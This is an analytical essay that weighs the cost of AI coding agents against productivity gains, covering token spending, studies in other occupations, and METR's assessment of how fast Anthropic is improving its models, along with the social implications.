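He and colleagues estimated a 46% gain in pull requests for the month when the company was spending $856 per developer. That exceeds the break-even point in all but the two worst cases. But 46% is probably too high, and their average gain over the months since adoption, 22%, would be close to the break-even point in the middle of the table.

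Some of the table's rows are too pessimistic. If a company measures finished work per developer, and its developers do the reviewing, the hours they spend on review have already lowered the result, so subtracting those hours again counts them twice. The review rows make most sense when the reviewers are outside the measured group, such as a security team that checks everyone else's changes.

The assumption about value matters more than the review hours. Companies hire developers because they expect the work to be worth more than it costs, and if it is, the tools pay off sooner. But a team normally does its most valuable work first, so the extra work that agents make possible is probably worth less than what the team already does. If the bill-splitting team already fixes every serious bug, its extra pull requests may go into dashboards and minor settings. If extra work is worth half as much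 as ordinary work, every percentage in the table doubles.

Developer pay also makes a large difference, because it varies by location far more than token prices do. For a developer who costs $4,000 a month, $856 is 21% of that cost. With a pass-through of 38%, pull requests would have to rise by 56% to cover the $856.

Falling prices could reduce the gain in delivered value needed to break even. In its filing, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. If the $856 fell by that much, to $514, the break-even gain would be 3.4%. But spending per developer at He's company rose twentyfold in nine months, so developers may respond to cheaper tasks by running more of them.

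Today's prices may also differ from what the service costs to provide. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion in the third quarter, a 15% margin, but had an operating loss of $567 million under normal accounting rules, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *Anthropic三季度营收同比增长1127% Claude营收170亿美元* (2026). Adjusted figures typically leave out costs such as paying staff in shares. On these numbers, customers cover most of the cost, so a subsidy can't account for much of the apparent gain.

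### Extreme token spending

Spending can vary widely around an average of $856. For example, the average is the same if 99 developers spend $300 each and one spends $55,900. To cover their cost, the tools would need to raise the value of most of these developers' work by only 2%, but the highest spender would have to produce nearly four developers' worth of extra work.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a *Fortune* report that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the highest-ranked user averaged 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, that one person's use would have cost over $1.4 million. To break even, it would have to produce as much value as about 94 developers who cost $15,000 a month each. At the same token price, all the employees' use would have cost more than $300 million.

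The actual bill was probably lower, because AI companies usually charge much less for text they have recently processed, which makes up most of what an agent sends. Using 281 billion tokens in 30 days averages about 108,000 a second. Nobody could read more than a tiny fraction of that, so almost all of the tokens must have been either work the user didn't check or text the agents were rereading.

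Meta ranked its employees by how many tokens they used, and Amazon's experience shows that a leaderboard can encourage people to give agents pointless tasks. The top user at Meta may have been running something very valuable, but the token count doesn't show whether that was so. A company that treats high spending on tokens as a sign of high productivity is counting a cost as a benefit.

### Gains in other kinds of work

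Studies from 2020 to 2023, well before agents became common, found large gains from AI in several other jobs. The models were much weaker than today's, so the results indicate which work suits AI rather than how large the gains would be now.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers who gained access at different times to an AI tool that suggested replies during customer chats. Workers with access resolved 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most.

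In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40% and raised the quality of their writing, as judged by other professionals, by 18%.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar trial with 758 management consultants. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. But on a task the researchers chose because the model would get it wrong, consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

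The percentages for support and coding are similar, but they measure different stages of the work. A resolved support problem is close to the final product because the customer has the answer, whereas a pull request still has to be reviewed, released and used. A 15% gain in support may therefore be worth more than a 24% gain in pull requests.

The number of workers and the cost of their time also matter. In an invented example, a country has 2 million developers who cost $15,000 a month each and 3 million support workers who cost $5,000. The developers spend $856 each on AI and merge 46% more pull requests, and the support workers gain 15% from tools that cost $75.

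| | Value of the gain per month | Cost of the tools | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, pass-through of 38% | $5.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Coding, pass-through of 1/6 | $2.3 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Customer support | $2.3 billion | $0.2 billion | $2.0 billion |

Coding is ahead in the first case and well behind in the second. Nobody knows the pass-through well enough to say which case is closer to the truth, and the support figure is based on a tool from before ChatGPT. But coding is a strong candidate even under unfavourable assumptions, because developers' time is expensive and agents affect so much of their work, a combination few other occupations share.

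### Benefits that bring in little revenue

Some of the other leading candidates for the most valuable use of AI barely appear in company accounts. By mid-2025, more than 70% of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied were unrelated to paid work. People asked for help with studying, cooking, health worries and letters to the council, and most of them paid nothing.

Economists can estimate the value of a free service by asking how much they would have to pay people to give it up. Collis and Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) and found an average of $98 a month, which implies a benefit of about $97 billion to American users in 2024. This method measures what people think the service is worth, which they can misjudge, just as developers can misjudge how much time they save. For example, someone who relies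 on a chatbot for bad medical advice would still want money to give it up.

Medicine has some of the best evidence that AI is valuable, although much of it involves specialised image-reading software rather than chatbots. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that AI-supported breast screening detected 29% more cancers than standard screening, while radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read. Earlier detection doesn't help every patient, because some cancers would never have caused harm. But if it saves even a few hundred lives, most people would value those lives far above the price of the software.

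Science is harder to value because its benefits take years to arrive and spread to people who never pay the inventor. Google DeepMind offers free access to the structures its AlphaFold system has predicted for more than 200 million proteins. Revenue from any drug that depends on one of those structures will go to a pharmaceutical company, not to AlphaFold, so a ranking of AI's uses by revenue would place AlphaFold near the bottom.

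The categories also overlap. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention research by Yang that looked for Claude Code users among 16,000 scientists, whose software is part of their scientific work. Rijo cites an example from Anthropic's filing, in which NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan and write navigation commands for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Both uses could count as coding or as science. If all software written by scientists is counted as coding, coding will look more valuable and science less, even though AI has achieved the same things.

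Coding also has an advantage in any comparison because it leaves records, such as commits on GitHub, while nobody counts the people who understood a tenancy agreement because a chatbot explained it. The evidence supports placing coding among AI's most valuable commercial uses, but it isn't good enough to rank coding above medicine, science or everyday help in value to society as a whole.

### Coding agents at AI companies

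Coding for AI research could be worth far more than its direct results. AI companies use agents to write training software, run experiments and analyse results, which may bring the next model sooner. If that model is better at research, it can speed up the development of the one after it.

The companies' engineers produce much more code than before. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code.

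Epoch AI tried to measure the amount of work rather than the number of lines. It examined OpenAI's public Codex repository, which received 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026. For each one, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the code would need to reproduce it by hand. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, spread the hours evenly over the days the contributor had made commits, and added up the daily totals for 41 core contributors.

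| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the last quarter, about one day in twelve contained more work than a person could do by hand in 24 hours. The rise since late 2025 is more convincing than the usually quoted rise from 2% to 8%, because the 2% represents only two days out of 101. The more recent rise is based on far more data and appears in both columns.

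The estimates for individual days are rough. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, easily enough to move a day from one category to the other. An engineer who works on a change for a week but commits only on Friday will appear to have done the whole week's work that day. These problems affect the level of the estimates more than the trend, unless contributors' habits changed. The estimated hours are only an upper limit on the time saved, and Epoch AI doesn't claim the extra work was more valuable.

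### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Extra code matters for AI progress only if it leads to better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to test this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment except free tokens, which it used mostly for the analysis.

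METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. From October 2025 on, Anthropic's models gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

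When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

People outside the AI labs also can't see much of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That view is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included, but the public can't test them.

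Like time horizons, the index mostly covers tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI had earlier found that AI progress had sped up, but it cautioned that AI may have improved less on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Anthropic's models have also begun to reach the top of some benchmarks in its index, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress had risen from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models hadn't caused the acceleration. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

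Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is believable, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during the project and later declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

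There is still some reason to trust the estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR used figures from the private version of the same document to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the two sides disagreed more about how to describe the number than about the number itself.

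### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's abilities depend partly on the computing used to train it and partly on better methods. If computing grows at its old rate, better methods have to make up the whole difference, so they would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. But finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' time, and experiments need computing too. If the two matter equally, then

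rate of new methods = √(researchers' work × computing for experiments)

If the computing available for experiments stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much work from researchers. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models.

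The match between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's figure comes from a chain of uncertain assumptions and the staff's figure is the kind of self-report that has been badly wrong before. Neither should be applied to ordinary developers, because Anthropic's researchers have unreleased models and huge amounts of computing power, and experiments on AI models often produce a score that an agent can use to check whether it is improving.

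Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the assumption that computing for experiments was unchanged. A company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing for the tests. Tadepalli uses a slightly different formula, in which

software progress = (researchers' work)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

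With computing fixed, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much work (2^(1/0.55)). If computing for experiments also doubles, it takes twice as much work, and the extra work accounts for only 55% of the acceleration. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share, after allowing for the growth in computing, is below 50%.

METR's confidence about computing concerned the computing used to train models, so this point about the computing used to test ideas doesn't contradict it. The disagreement is partly about how to divide the credit. If Anthropic bought more computing because agents had made it more useful, AI is indirectly responsible for some of computing's share. But Tadepalli's lower figure is more useful to a company deciding whether agents alone would speed up its research.

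### Faster progress and social benefit

Even if METR's central estimate is right, it measures how quickly models improve, not how much people benefit. If models improve at twice the old rate for a year, the models available at the end of that year arrive a year early. The benefit is the extra year of using them, which could be very large if they help cure a disease and small if they mostly produce more apps that nobody uses.

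Faster progress also leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Speed can be worth more to a company than to society, because some of the customers a faster company gains would otherwise have gone to a competitor. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to slow down. The two positions are consistent if each company needs agents to keep up but all of them would prefer a slower race. Heavy spending on coding agents would then look like proof of their value, even if everyone would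 have been better off with less of it.
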